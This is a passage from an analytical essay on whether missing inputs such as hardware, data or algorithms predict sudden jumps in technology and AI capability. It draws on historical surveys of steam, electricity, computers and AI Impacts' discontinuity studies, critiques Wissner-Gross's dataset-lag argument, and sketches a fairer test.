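Crafts's estimates exclude any gains that steam made possible in other industries. These were probably small before 1850, since inventors had originally developed the main advances in textile machinery for other sources of power, but they may have been larger afterwards. Crafts cites Nathan Rosenberg and Manuel Trajtenberg's work on the Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861. Its better valves gave a steadier flow of power from less fuel, and Rosenberg and Trajtenberg argue that this helped manufacturers to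 cluster together and operate on a larger scale. Including such gains would strengthen the case that steam's main effect came late.

Steam supports the idea that missing inputs delay new technologies less clearly than electricity does. The boiler was a complement to the high-pressure engine, but for much of the delay after Watt, engineers were still improving the engine itself. In AI, this resembles a long series of better algorithms at least as much as an old algorithm that lacked the hardware it needed.

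### Computers and the productivity paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American total factor productivity grew about 1.4% a year from 1890 to 1966, but only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) compares this slowdown with electrification. A new general-purpose technology needs new equipment, skills, kinds of organisation and regulations, which usually take decades to put in place. David had argued since 1989 that the slowdown was probably such a transition, though he didn't think a recovery was guaranteed.

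Some of the delay may be a measurement error. Wladawsky-Berger (2019) quotes Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, who argue that firms must make large intangible investments, many of which go unmeasured, before a general-purpose technology reaches its potential. Reorganising a company, for example, takes workers' time but adds little to recorded output.

In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts doubts that computers were slow to raise productivity. The working paper on steam puts the contribution of information and communications technology to American labour productivity growth at 0.68 percentage points a year in 1974–90, well above steam's contribution in any period. For Crafts, the puzzle is why economists expected more from computers so soon.

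American labour productivity growth did recover, rising from 1.54% a year in 1991–95 to 2.43% in 1996–2001. The contribution of information technology rose from 0.87 to 1.79 percentage points, enough to account for the whole increase. David's analogy was right about the direction of change. But "decades, rather than years" is a very loose forecast, and someone who accepted it in 1989 could not have known from it whether to expect the recovery in 1996 or 2010.

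### Disputes over the category

Some historians doubt that general-purpose technologies are a useful category. Even David and Wright worry that the concept is "getting out of hand", since published lists include railways, lasers, the internet and the factory system. The economic historian Alexander Field objects that the cotton gin had one purpose but arguably large effects, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes but little economic importance. He also argues that the steam turbine was the critical invention for commercial electric power, and that the dynamo, which David and others emphasise, had been under development for decades.

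In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey defend the category by narrowing it to technologies with six characteristics. One is a lack of close substitutes, which rules out the felt-tipped pen. They also regard electricity as an evolving body of knowledge that no single device represents, so the choice between the dynamo and the turbine matters little to them.

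This reply makes lags hard to measure, because if a technology has no unique date of arrival, the lag depends on an arbitrary starting point. Electricity's lag to 1919 is 52 years if counted from the practical dynamo of 1867, 38 years from the first public power station in 1881, and 25 years from 1894, a starting date that other economists have used. A forecaster could defend any of these figures, though the longest is about twice the shortest.

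Statistical tests haven't settled whether electricity was an unusually general technology. Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas found that later patents cited electrical inventions less widely than some other kinds of invention, which suggests it was not. Bekar and colleagues answer that a patent for a household appliance seldom cites the invention of electric power, and that firms left much of their factory redesign unpatented. Their objection seems right, but it also means patents offer little independent support for the theory.

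A slowdown followed by a surge is not inevitable. Bekar and colleagues trace that prediction to the first models, including Helpman and Trajtenberg's, which typically assume that only one general-purpose technology is in use at a time and that everyone recognises its value as soon as it arrives. Later models don't require the pattern. Lasers spread through industry, medicine and shops without much disruption, apparently because they fitted into existing ways of working. Other candidates never reach the surge, and histories of steam and electricity leave out these failures. Hydrogen fuel cells, for example, have many of the right properties but have not become efficient enough to spread widely.

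### What carries over to AI

The historical lags mostly measure the time until a technology changed the economy, which can be long after it first worked. Woolf's engines ran in Cornish mines decades before high pressure spread to textile mills, and Ford was using unit drive at its Highland Park plant around the time of the First World War. A capability jump in AI more closely resembles those first successes. An AI developer doesn't have to wait for old factories to wear out before training a new model, so the 40-year and 80-year lags are poor estimates of the time between an algorithm's invention and the arrival of the hardware or data it needs. They are more relevant to how soon businesses will benefit from an AI system that already works, although software can spread faster than buildings.

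The dependence on complements does carry over, because it doesn't require any particular length of delay. The best evidence comes from Britain, where electrical methods were already available from abroad and productivity growth rose as the grid brought cheap power. American experience also suggests that the arrival of a late complement is a better guide to timing than the original invention. Power stations had existed for almost four decades before the surge of the 1920s, but utility prices fell only a few years before it. However, historians chose cheap power as the important complement after seeing the result. In 1917 an observer would also have had to know that factory owners were ready to rebuild, and that wages were about to make rebuilding more attractive.

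Early use in an unusual niche may be a more practical sign. Cornish mines adopted high-pressure steam first because coal was expensive there, which made saving fuel more valuable. Similarly, an AI method might first succeed where data is unusually plentiful or computation unusually cheap. That would show that the method works and help forecasters identify what it lacks elsewhere. Observers could have seen the Cornish engines working several decades before high-pressure steam spread more widely, but they could not have used them to predict when a better boiler would arrive.

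Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's point about forecasting applies to AI with few changes, since chipmakers and AI developers also plan around each other's products. This implies that good forecasts shorten the lag between a chip's release and the resulting capability jump, which is the lag forecasters rely on for warning. If developers know a chip's specifications a year ahead, they can have the method and data ready when it ships, and the jump may follow almost at once. The chip's announcement would then give more warning than its release.

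## Surveys of past technologies: how often jumps occur and what preceded them

Steam, electricity and computers are famous successes, so they can't show how often technologies jump. AI Impacts tried to find out by measuring jumps in many technologies, from pyramids to superconductors.

### Choosing and measuring the trends

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have progressed abruptly. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, some came from Facebook and Quora, and others from image searches for graphs with sudden changes. The project also offered rewards for good examples, ranging from $50 to $500 according to Discover. Researchers then looked for a measure with enough data, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day. They left out measures that would jump for trivial reasons, such as the number of live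 fish in Times Square. They did not finish investigating about fifty of the suggestions, and the completed work covers 38 trends in 21 areas.

Researchers measured the discontinuity in each new record as the years of progress it represented at the previous rate, minus the years that had actually passed. A record that stood still for a century and then made a century's expected progress at once would therefore have a discontinuity of zero. This method doesn't count jumps that only make up for lost time, though an overhang might produce such jumps.

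Researchers at AI Impacts chose by eye whether the earlier trend was linear or exponential and when a new trend had begun. They called a jump robust if they judged that it lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. The jump in European book production after the invention of the printing press is not robust, because they had only one figure per century or half-century, and a figure a hundred years ahead of such a trend isn't very surprising.

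The size of even a robust jump can depend heavily on which curve is fitted to the past trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply towards a particular date. The earlier growth of warships was closer to a hyperbola.

### How often the trends jumped

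Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one discontinuity of more than ten years, and twelve had a robust one of more than 100 years. The 88 discontinuities came from 63 events, because one event can affect several trends. Ten events produced robust discontinuities of more than 100 years, and another five produced robust discontinuities of 10 to 100 years. The other 48 departed from trends too unclear for the discontinuity to be remarkable.

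| Event | Measure | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
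| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Yttrium superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarises these results for the project. It gives the number of trends as 37 at the start and 38 at the end, but the counts of events agree. AI Impacts uses 38 in its calculations.

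The estimated frequency of jumps depends on how it is averaged. Grace reports that large, robust jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.1% a year per trend. The project page also gives a rate of about 0.02% a year for discontinuities across all the years studied. The first figure averages the rates of the individual trends, whereas the second pools their years. If one trend has one jump in 100 years and another has none in 1,900, the average of their rates is 0.5% a year, but the pooled rate is 0.05%. Pooling gives great weight to trends that cover thousands of years, often with poor data.

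At a rate of 0.1% a year, someone following 100 trends would expect one such jump per decade. These jumps accounted for only 1.4% of new data points but 14% of total progress in the average trend. AI Impacts warns that its frequencies are at best a loose upper bound for similar technologies, because it looked for trends that seemed likely to jump. It may also have missed some jumps, since it studied certain trends for only short periods.

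The figures are hard to apply to AI, where records are short and much smaller jumps may matter. Only two of the trends involved AI. One was performance in the image-recognition contest that AlexNet won, and the other was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. Neither had a discontinuity of more than ten years, and the chess trend was so smooth that Grace remarks on a point four years ahead of it.

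Jumps were also more common in product features, such as a ship's size, which had 4.6 discontinuities per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else. A feature can improve suddenly because someone decides to pay for it. The Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, could send a shell 25 miles up, but it was inaccurate and carried a small payload. Grace suggests that such a gun had been feasible for some time but hadn't been worth building. Similarly, a lack of funding caused most of the eight-year delay between the two Atlantic telegraph cables. In such cases, money or demand was the last requirement to be met, so nobody could have predicted the date from a record of technical inputs.

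### Gradual progress past a threshold

Aeroplanes had been flying for sixteen years when one first crossed the Atlantic without stopping. Passenger ships held the record for the fastest crossing until June 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber across in about 16 hours. AI Impacts puts their average speed at 106 knots, roughly four times that of the fastest liner.

Aircraft speed rose gradually for years before any aircraft had the range to cross the Atlantic, so many years of gains entered the Atlantic record at once. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour in 1903, close to the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. Grace points out that if it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing required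 about 1,600 miles. The data in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* support this explanation, since airspeed had only one discontinuity of more than ten years between 1903 and 1976, and it came in 1956.

Aircraft range may not explain the exact year of the Atlantic crossing. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for the flight but suspended it during the First World War, and several teams prepared to compete after the war ended. Someone tracking only range might have expected the crossing somewhat earlier.

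The intercontinental missile had a similar threshold, but physics also linked its range to its speed. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so its range depends on its launch speed. If one ignores air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, the maximum range is R = v²/g, where v is launch speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A range of 1,600 miles requires a launch speed of about five kilometres a second, or a horizontal speed of about 6,900 knots at the best launch angle. Any ballistic missile that could cross the Atlantic in the 1950s would therefore have been far faster than the aircraft of the time.

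The Soviet R-7 passed its first successful test in August 1957. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates its speed at about 10,000 knots, with considerable uncertainty. This uncertainty hardly affects the result, because the discontinuity would be less than a century of progress at the earlier rate only if the missile's horizontal speed was below 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have travelled less than 300 kilometres.

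Grace argues that someone watching the trends could plausibly have foreseen this jump. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and the formula gives the speed rockets needed. Suppose a rocket had reached half that speed and rocket speeds were doubling every five years. It could travel only a quarter of the distance, so it would not appear in the Atlantic record, but an observer could expect the jump in about five years. This is a good argument for tracking the component that is improving as well as the headline record. However, Grace made the argument with hindsight and doesn't cite anyone who used the trends to predict the date.

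An ordinary improvement can also become famous by crossing a threshold, without producing a discontinuity. The Haber process made nitrogen fertiliser using less energy than earlier methods. AI Impacts' *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress* suggests that the gain in efficiency was not unusually large and probably just made the process affordable. The world then switched to it gradually.

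### Jumps that followed new science

Nuclear weapons were far more powerful than any trend in conventional explosives suggested. Over about a thousand years, the energy of the best explosives rose from roughly half to twice that of the same weight of TNT. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 released about 4,500 times as much energy as its weight in TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* finds that this jump equalled over 3,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, even under alternative versions of the earlier trend.

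Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, attributes the size of the jump to the difference between chemical and nuclear energy. Nuclear reactions typically release about a hundred thousand times as much energy per unit of weight, and there is a wide gap between the best chemical fuels and the weakest nuclear ones. Physicists discovered nuclear fission only in 1938, so new knowledge was certainly necessary.

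The discovery of fission made the atomic bomb conceivable, but the supply of uranium and plutonium then limited how soon it could be built. About 90% of the Manhattan Project's cost went on building factories and producing these materials. If the project had not been secret, outsiders could have learned something about the timing from the factories.

The jump also depends on measuring energy per unit of weight. AI Impacts estimates that building one more early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, compared with about $10,500 for TNT itself. With development costs included, the bomb's figure rises to $111,000. The comparison is rough because the TNT price excludes the rest of a conventional bomb, but it shows no sign of a jump in explosive power per dollar.

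Superconductors are a clearer example of novelty. These materials lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, and the record for that temperature had risen slowly since 1911. The accepted theory seemed to rule out anything much above 30 kelvin (K), or 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1983 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller turned from the usual metal alloys to oxides, and in 1986 they found one that superconducted at about 35 K. Other researchers explored similar materials, and the record reached 93 K in 1987.

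AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* measures the first discovery as a 26-year discontinuity and the second as a 140-year one. Grace does not count the first as robust because the earlier trend was uneven. It was still a useful warning because it contradicted the accepted limit and opened up a new class of materials. Anyone who recognised its importance had about a year's notice of the larger jump. AI Impacts gives no indication that a long-awaited piece of equipment had arrived.

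Such a jump may also mean more fast progress is coming. In a quick check, Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a discontinuity. For superconductors, the rate rose from 0.41 to 5.7 K a year. But the faster pace did not last for materials at ordinary pressure. Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures* reports that a record of about 133 K stood for more than 30 years before researchers raised it to about 150 K.

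### A less selective survey

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had also studied ship sizes for AI Impacts' project, tried to reduce the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a general list, Wikipedia's history of technology. He judged each one, mostly after reading its encyclopedia entry. He thought 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, or 24% of the whole list.

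Sempere then assumed that a third of the twelve would qualify as large and robust under AI Impacts' stricter approach. That leaves four of the 50 technologies, or 8%, which he rounded to about 10%, compared with 32% of AI Impacts' trends. A lower share would be expected because his list was not compiled to find jumps, although the two percentages count different things, technologies in one case and single measured trends in the other.

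The two projects had eight technologies in common. Sempere considered seven of them plausible big discontinuities, but AI Impacts found a discontinuity in only three. If the same proportion held for all twelve of his big cases, about five would count as discontinuities, which is close to his adjusted estimate. Eight cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that a technology's reputation is a poor guide to whether its progress jumped.

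To estimate an annual rate, Sempere measured how long the technologies with big jumps, excluding printing, took to have their first. He counted from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. The average wait was 88 years, which implies roughly a 1% chance per year for a technology that eventually jumps. Multiplying this by the 10% chance that a technology jumps at all gives about 0.1% per year. This matches AI Impacts' average, but it is weak confirmation because the result depends on the assumed one-third and on the starting dates he chose. The average wait was 1,055 years when printing was included and the count began at each technology's first mention.

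Sempere raised his estimate for AI to a 30% chance of a large, robust discontinuity, at perhaps 2% a year if one was going to happen. He said this adjustment was not principled. The historical survey is therefore only a starting point, and most of the final estimate comes from judgments about AI itself.

### Searching for released overhangs

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for the catch-up jumps that the original method excludes. He wanted to know what would happen if governments banned progress in AI capabilities for several years while chips kept improving. If the unused hardware formed an overhang, progress should be very fast after the ban until it returns to its earlier trend.

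Heninger examined several hundred graphs from AI Impacts' case studies and a database of 135 technology cost and production records. He looked for cases where steady growth paused for an outside reason and then recovered rapidly because inputs had improved. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 as the Second World War diverted industry, and apart from a new record in 1947, it did not resume in earnest until 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft in the meantime, but private buyers could readily obtain them only after 1958.

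Jet-powered cars then raised the land speed record by 164 miles an hour per year for two years, up from 1.8, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records*. The record still did not quite return to its earlier trend, and another pause followed. Few people spent much money on land speed records, so jet engines may have gone unused longer than they would have in a more valuable field.

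Most of the technologies in the hundreds of graphs never had a pause imposed from outside, so finding only one near match is weaker evidence against overhangs than it may seem. Far fewer of the graphs are real tests, and some of those lack data. Heninger considered America's prohibition of alcohol from 1920 to 1933, for example, but could not find comparable production costs from before and after it.

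He also excluded pauses that came from within a technology, which are relevant to whether missing inputs delay jumps. Progress in optical cables slowed between the third and fourth generations and then caught up with its old trend. Most new generations had needed one major change, but the fourth needed three that worked together. This resembles the fixed-proportions model, in which the first two improvements achieve little until the third arrives.

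Critics of Heninger's conclusion proposed the American navy as another example of an overhang. Treaties restricted warship construction between the world wars, while aircraft and the methods of launching them from ships kept improving. One critic, counting each small escort carrier as 30% of a full-sized one, calculated that the American carrier fleet grew about eightfold during the Second World War. Heninger found a similar pattern in total American naval tonnage, but not in the tonnage of most other great powers. A naval history writer persuaded him that the tonnage data were unreliable, and in places wrong by a factor of ten. The war would also have led to a huge building programme without any treaties, so the growth is poor evidence of an overhang.

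Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs are uncommon after bans. Governments seldom lift restrictions completely, and investors and skilled workers may move elsewhere in the meantime. A ban can also slow progress in the input by removing its customers. Jet engine development, however, could continue without car racers, who bought a negligible share of the engines.

Whether AI resembles land speed records in this respect depends on who else would pay for better chips during a pause. A commenter on *against argument from overhang risk* imagines a three-year pause during which Nvidia releases three more generations of consumer graphics cards. If each generation runs AI models four times as fast as the last, the same money would buy 64 times as much computing when the pause ends. Gamers and other customers could fund some of that progress. But Heninger notes that AI is a major market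 for graphics processors and the only market for Google's specialised AI chips, so a broad ban would probably slow progress on both. A ban on training new models but not on running existing ones would reduce demand less, so the overhang could be larger.

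## Comparing lags: old algorithms and recent datasets

AI Impacts' survey was mostly about other technologies. The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross looked at AI alone in *Datasets Over Algorithms*, his 2016 essay for the website Edge. He took six of the most publicised advances of the previous thirty years and counted how many years before each one its key algorithm was published and its key dataset was released.

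| Advance | Key algorithm | Lag in years | Key dataset | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical machine translation | 17 | Text from Google's web and news pages | 0 |
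| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg and similar texts | 1 |
| GoogLeNet nears human object recognition, 2014 | Convolutional neural network | 25 | ImageNet's labelled photographs | 4 |
| DeepMind's program matches humans at 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment | 2 |

The lags average 18.2 years for algorithms and 2.7 years for datasets. Wissner-Gross infers that a shortage of good datasets may have held back many breakthroughs. He suggests that the algorithms are often already in the literature, and that a large, high-quality dataset brings them into use. The fixed-proportions model predicts this pattern if data arrives last.

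However, all six cases are famous successes. The list has no datasets that led to no breakthrough, and no algorithms that still lack the data they need or that never worked, so it can't show how well a new dataset predicts a breakthrough. Judging by AI Impacts' results, the chess and image-recognition entries may not be capability jumps.

### How recent a dataset would be by chance

Suppose a field replaces its standard dataset every five years, and breakthroughs come at random times unrelated to data. At the time of a breakthrough, the newest dataset is equally likely to be any age from zero to five years, so its average age is 2.5 years. This is almost the same as Wissner-Gross's 2.7 years, even though the datasets in this example have no effect on when breakthroughs happen.

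Irregular releases raise the newest dataset's average age, because a random date is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. If the gaps between releases have mean m and standard deviation s, the average age is (m/2)(1 + s²/m²). With gaps that alternate between two and eight years, the mean gap is still five years, but the average age is 3.4 years, compared with 2.5 years for evenly spaced releases.

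*Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) compares people with machines on several collections of recordings. The papers it cites for these collections date from 1984 (spoken digits), 1988 (questions about a naval database), 1990 (letters of the alphabet) and 1992 (newspaper sentences and telephone conversations). By those dates, the newest collection was on average 1.5 years old between 1984 and 1992, half of Wissner-Gross's three-year lag for speech.

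The same reasoning can explain the algorithms' age. If one family of methods replaces another every 36 years, the family in use will be 18 years old on average. The difference between the 18.2-year lag for algorithms and the 2.7-year lag for datasets may therefore show only that researchers replace datasets more often than they replace families of algorithms. A short dataset lag is evidence that data mattered if it is shorter than the field's normal release rate would produce, and Wissner-Gross doesn't give that rate.

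Datasets also define many of the achievements. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) describes how a US government intervention in the 1980s led AI researchers to measure progress by predictive accuracy on example datasets. New datasets have often come with new tests. Nobody could have matched human scores in the Arcade Learning Environment before it existed, so its release date limits how long the lag can be. A new test also has no earlier trend, which makes it hard to tell whether progress jumped.

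### Two rules for dating

Wissner-Gross counts an algorithm's age from the paper that founded its family, but often counts a dataset's age from its latest version. He calls five of the six algorithms a "variant" of the original. The advances may not have been possible until someone made the changes that produced those variants.

The algorithm lag for Google's translation system depends on which paper it is counted from. *Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2005), a tutorial by a Google researcher, explains the early approach of 1990. To translate a foreign sentence f, the program looks for the English sentence e with the highest value of p(e) × p(f|e), where p(e) measures whether e is good English and p(f|e) measures how well e accounts for f. In 2002, Och and Hermann Ney published a more general version that can combine many scores, each with its own weight. Counting from that paper reduces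 the algorithm lag from 17 years to three.

Dating Watson's texts and the Atari games from their first versions raises the average dataset lag from 2.7 to 10.2 years. Watson's texts were a year old counting from their 2010 update, but Wikipedia, one of the sources, had existed since 2001. The Arcade Learning Environment made the Atari games easy for a program to play, but the console dates from 1977.

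Wissner-Gross could fairly reply that the games were of little use to researchers until someone built software connecting them to a learning program. But by that standard, an algorithm shouldn't count as available until someone has made it work on the relevant kind of problem. Either rule is defensible if it applies to both algorithms and datasets.

### Speech and chess

The 1994 speech entry is wrong. Wissner-Gross describes it as human-level recognition of spontaneous speech, but the *Wall Street Journal* recordings are of people reading sentences aloud. Even on those, *Human benchmarks for speaker independent large vocabulary recognition performance* (van Leeuwen, van den Berg and Steeneken, 1995) reports that machines got 12.6% of words wrong, compared with 2.6% for native listeners.

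Spontaneous speech was much harder to recognise. Lippmann reports that in 1994 a recogniser that was among the best on newspaper sentences had an error rate of about 67% on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations. By 1996 the rate had fallen to 43%, partly because of more training data. Human transcribers' error rate was about 4%. In one experiment, people held conversations and later read the transcripts aloud. The machine's error rate was 52.6% on the original conversations and 28.8% on the readings.

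Machines reached roughly human accuracy on Switchboard more than twenty years later. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported an error rate of 5.8% for Microsoft's system and 5.9% for professional transcribers. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017), from IBM, reported a human error rate of 5.1% using a more careful transcription process. Microsoft's system matched that figure later in 2017.

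This case is a better entry for the table, and it supports the opposite conclusion. The main training recordings were Switchboard, which dates from 1992, and Fisher, a larger collection from 2004. The dataset lag is therefore 24 or 12 years, depending on which one counts as the key dataset. Replacing the 1994 claim with this case raises the average dataset lag to between 4.2 and 6.2 years. Error rates had levelled off at around 15% in the mid-2000s, when both collections were available, so these recordings were not the last missing input.

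The chess entry is doubtful for a different reason. Deep Blue's programmers used the 700,000 games to build an "extended book", which scored opening moves by factors such as how often grandmasters had played them and with what results. Deep Blue sometimes played a highly scored move immediately, and otherwise the scores slightly biased its search. In the second game of the 1997 match, the extended book supplied eight moves automatically and influenced two more. After Kasparov played a new move on move 19, the program had to rely on its search for the rest of the game, which it won.

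The team came up with the idea of the extended book in 1991, so the six-year lag measures the age of a technique for using grandmaster games, not the age of the data. Deep Blue's predecessors had used the same technique without beating a world champion.

The translation entry is sounder, although it may overstate the importance of single-language text. Wissner-Gross describes a collection of more than 1.8 trillion tokens, whereas Och reports training on 219 billion words of single-language web text, which helped the system produce fluent sentences. The system also needed parallel text, documents paired with their translations, to learn to translate. Och found that doubling the parallel text added 2.5 points on a 100-point measure of translation quality, while doubling the single-language news text added only 0.5. The best research system in the 2005 evaluation scored 51 for Arabic, compared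 with an estimated 63 for human translators.

### Adding hardware

Wissner-Gross's comparison has no column for hardware. The engineers' own accounts help to fill it in for chess, translation and the corrected speech entry.

| Advance | Algorithm lag | Dataset lag | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 14 years | 6 years | Custom chips, revised since 1996: at most 1 year |
| Google translation, 2005 | 17 years, or 3 from the 2002 version | 0 years | Google's computing infrastructure, in use by 2005 |
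| Conversational speech, 2016 | 19 years, from the LSTM | 12 or 24 years | Many GPUs working together: 2 years, from the technique that linked them |

*IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes a machine with 480 custom chips. IBM spent three years designing a new chip for the 1996 match, which Deep Blue lost, and then made a major revision to the chip for the rematch. One of Hsu's original goals was to see what would happen if an earlier type of chess machine ran a thousand times faster. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, so new hardware is more likely to have been the last input needed than a six-year-old way of choosing openings, though it was probably not the only one. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001), a review of game-playing programs, credits their success to better understanding of the problems and new algorithms as well as faster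 hardware.

For translation, hardware and data are hard to separate. In *The machines do the translating*, Och (2005) wrote that Google's infrastructure made it easy to run many experiments and work with huge datasets. The model built from web text contained 45.6 billion sequences of five words and 1.5 terabytes of counts. The text was therefore much less useful to a laboratory that couldn't store and search that much data.

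In speech recognition, the networks were trained on about 2,000 hours of recordings. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, estimate that this would have taken many weeks or even months on a single GPU. They trained on many GPUs at once, using a 2014 technique that greatly reduced how much information the processors had to exchange, and they call the resulting speed critical to their work. But the 2016 system also combined several kinds of network and used a new way to train LSTMs, which cut their errors by 5–10% in early tests. The recordings were therefore not the last input to arrive, but it is unclear from this case whether hardware or methods came last.

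Engineers replace chips often, so recent hardware is expected by chance, and the new column does not show that hardware sets the date. If a new generation arrives every two years, the newest is one year old on average. Long lags are more informative, because an input that had been available for twelve years was clearly not enough by itself. Short lags leave several candidates for the last missing input, which in most of these cases include new hardware, new data and a new version of the algorithm.

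### Four breakthroughs and four sources of data

In Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* (2025), the AI researcher Jack Morris makes a similar argument about deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. He identifies four major breakthroughs and argues that each let researchers train models on a new source of data.

| Breakthrough | Morris's date | New source of data |
|---|---|---|
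| Deep neural networks | 2012 | ImageNet |
| Transformers and large language models | 2017 | Text from the web |
| Learning from human feedback | 2022 | People's judgments of what makes a good answer |
| Reasoning models | 2024 | Verifiers, such as calculators and compilers |

Morris argues that the underlying methods all existed by the 1990s. The standard training objective for language models goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and an important family of reinforcement-learning methods dates from 1992. He also thinks other architectures could have replaced the famous ones. As an example, he cites researchers who spent about a year adjusting a state-space language model until it performed about as well as a transformer trained on the same data. He takes this as a hint that a dataset limits how much any model can learn from it.

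Paul Christiano and colleagues published a method for training models with human feedback in 2017. Morris gives a later date, saying that, to his knowledge, OpenAI first proposed the method in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites both papers. In the 2017 version, people compared pairs of short video clips of a program's behaviour. A second model learned to predict which clip they would prefer, and its predictions became the reward for reinforcement learning. The earlier date supports Morris's view that the ideas behind breakthroughs are usually older than they seem. It also shows that OpenAI created the data for an existing method, by paying people to make the judgments five years after the method was published.

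Morris's sources of data are not new in the way that Wissner-Gross's datasets are. Compilers have existed since the 1950s, and people have always been able to say which of two answers they prefer. Morris dates each source from when developers first used it at scale, which usually requires a successful method. The source and the breakthrough will therefore have nearly the same date even if the method was the missing input. This dating also gives a forecaster no warning, since the first large-scale use of a source is the breakthrough.

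Web text is a difficult case for this comparison. In 2005, Google's translation system was already using 219 billion words of it, about 24 times the size of the more carefully selected OpenWebText. The system learned only how often short sequences of words occurred, so it could not use most of the information in a long document. But a large quantity of web text was already in use twelve years before the transformer.

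This supports the reply that new methods made old sources usable. At the amounts of compute typical of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the efficiency gains they measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. But they estimate that all algorithmic progress together may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold for training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP. The transformer's value therefore depended on hardware as well as data.

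We can roughly estimate how much longer progress might have taken without transformers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the compute used in notable frontier training runs has grown by about 4.5 times a year since 2010. If a transformer is 29 times as efficient as an LSTM, as in the more demanding of Gundlach and colleagues' comparisons, developers using LSTMs would have needed about 2.2 more years of compute growth to catch up. If it is 1,000 times as efficient, they would have needed about 4.6 years. These estimates may be too low, since companies might have bought fewer chips without the transformer's success, but they could be too high if someone had soon found another good architecture.

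The state-space model is weak evidence that researchers would have quickly found a substitute for the transformer. Its developers had a transformer to compare it with, and they knew that their data and hardware could produce a good result. Equal scores also don't show that both models had reached the dataset's limit, because a third method might learn more from the same text. Morris's argument is strongest as a claim that several architectures could eventually have done the same job, but the timing of a jump depends on how soon someone would have found one.

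### Designing a fair test

A better comparison would choose its cases before looking at which ones succeeded. One model is the survey of conventional algorithms described in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Thompson and Sherry, 2022), which drew on 57 textbooks and nearly 1,140 research papers. About half of the algorithm families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enough to transform how people could use them. A list of famous algorithms would have missed most of the families that improved little. For AI, researchers could start with every task in the evaluation programmes and textbooks of a given period, including tasks on which progress was slow and datasets that hardly anyone used.

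Researchers would apply the same dating rules to every input. For each task, they would record the first version and the latest major version of both the method and the dataset, and when enough hardware became affordable. They would also need a test that is older than the new dataset, or that they could run on older systems, to provide an earlier trend for comparison. People who don't know when the jumps occurred should choose the key inputs. Otherwise, it is too easy to start from a success and pick whichever dataset came out shortly before it.

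The main comparison would be between years soon after a dataset's release and other years. Suppose researchers track 40 tasks for 25 years, which gives 1,000 task-years, and 300 of these fall within three years of a dataset's release.

| | Task-years | Capability jumps | Jumps per task-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within three years of a new dataset | 300 | 12 | 4% |
| All other years | 700 | 14 | 2% |

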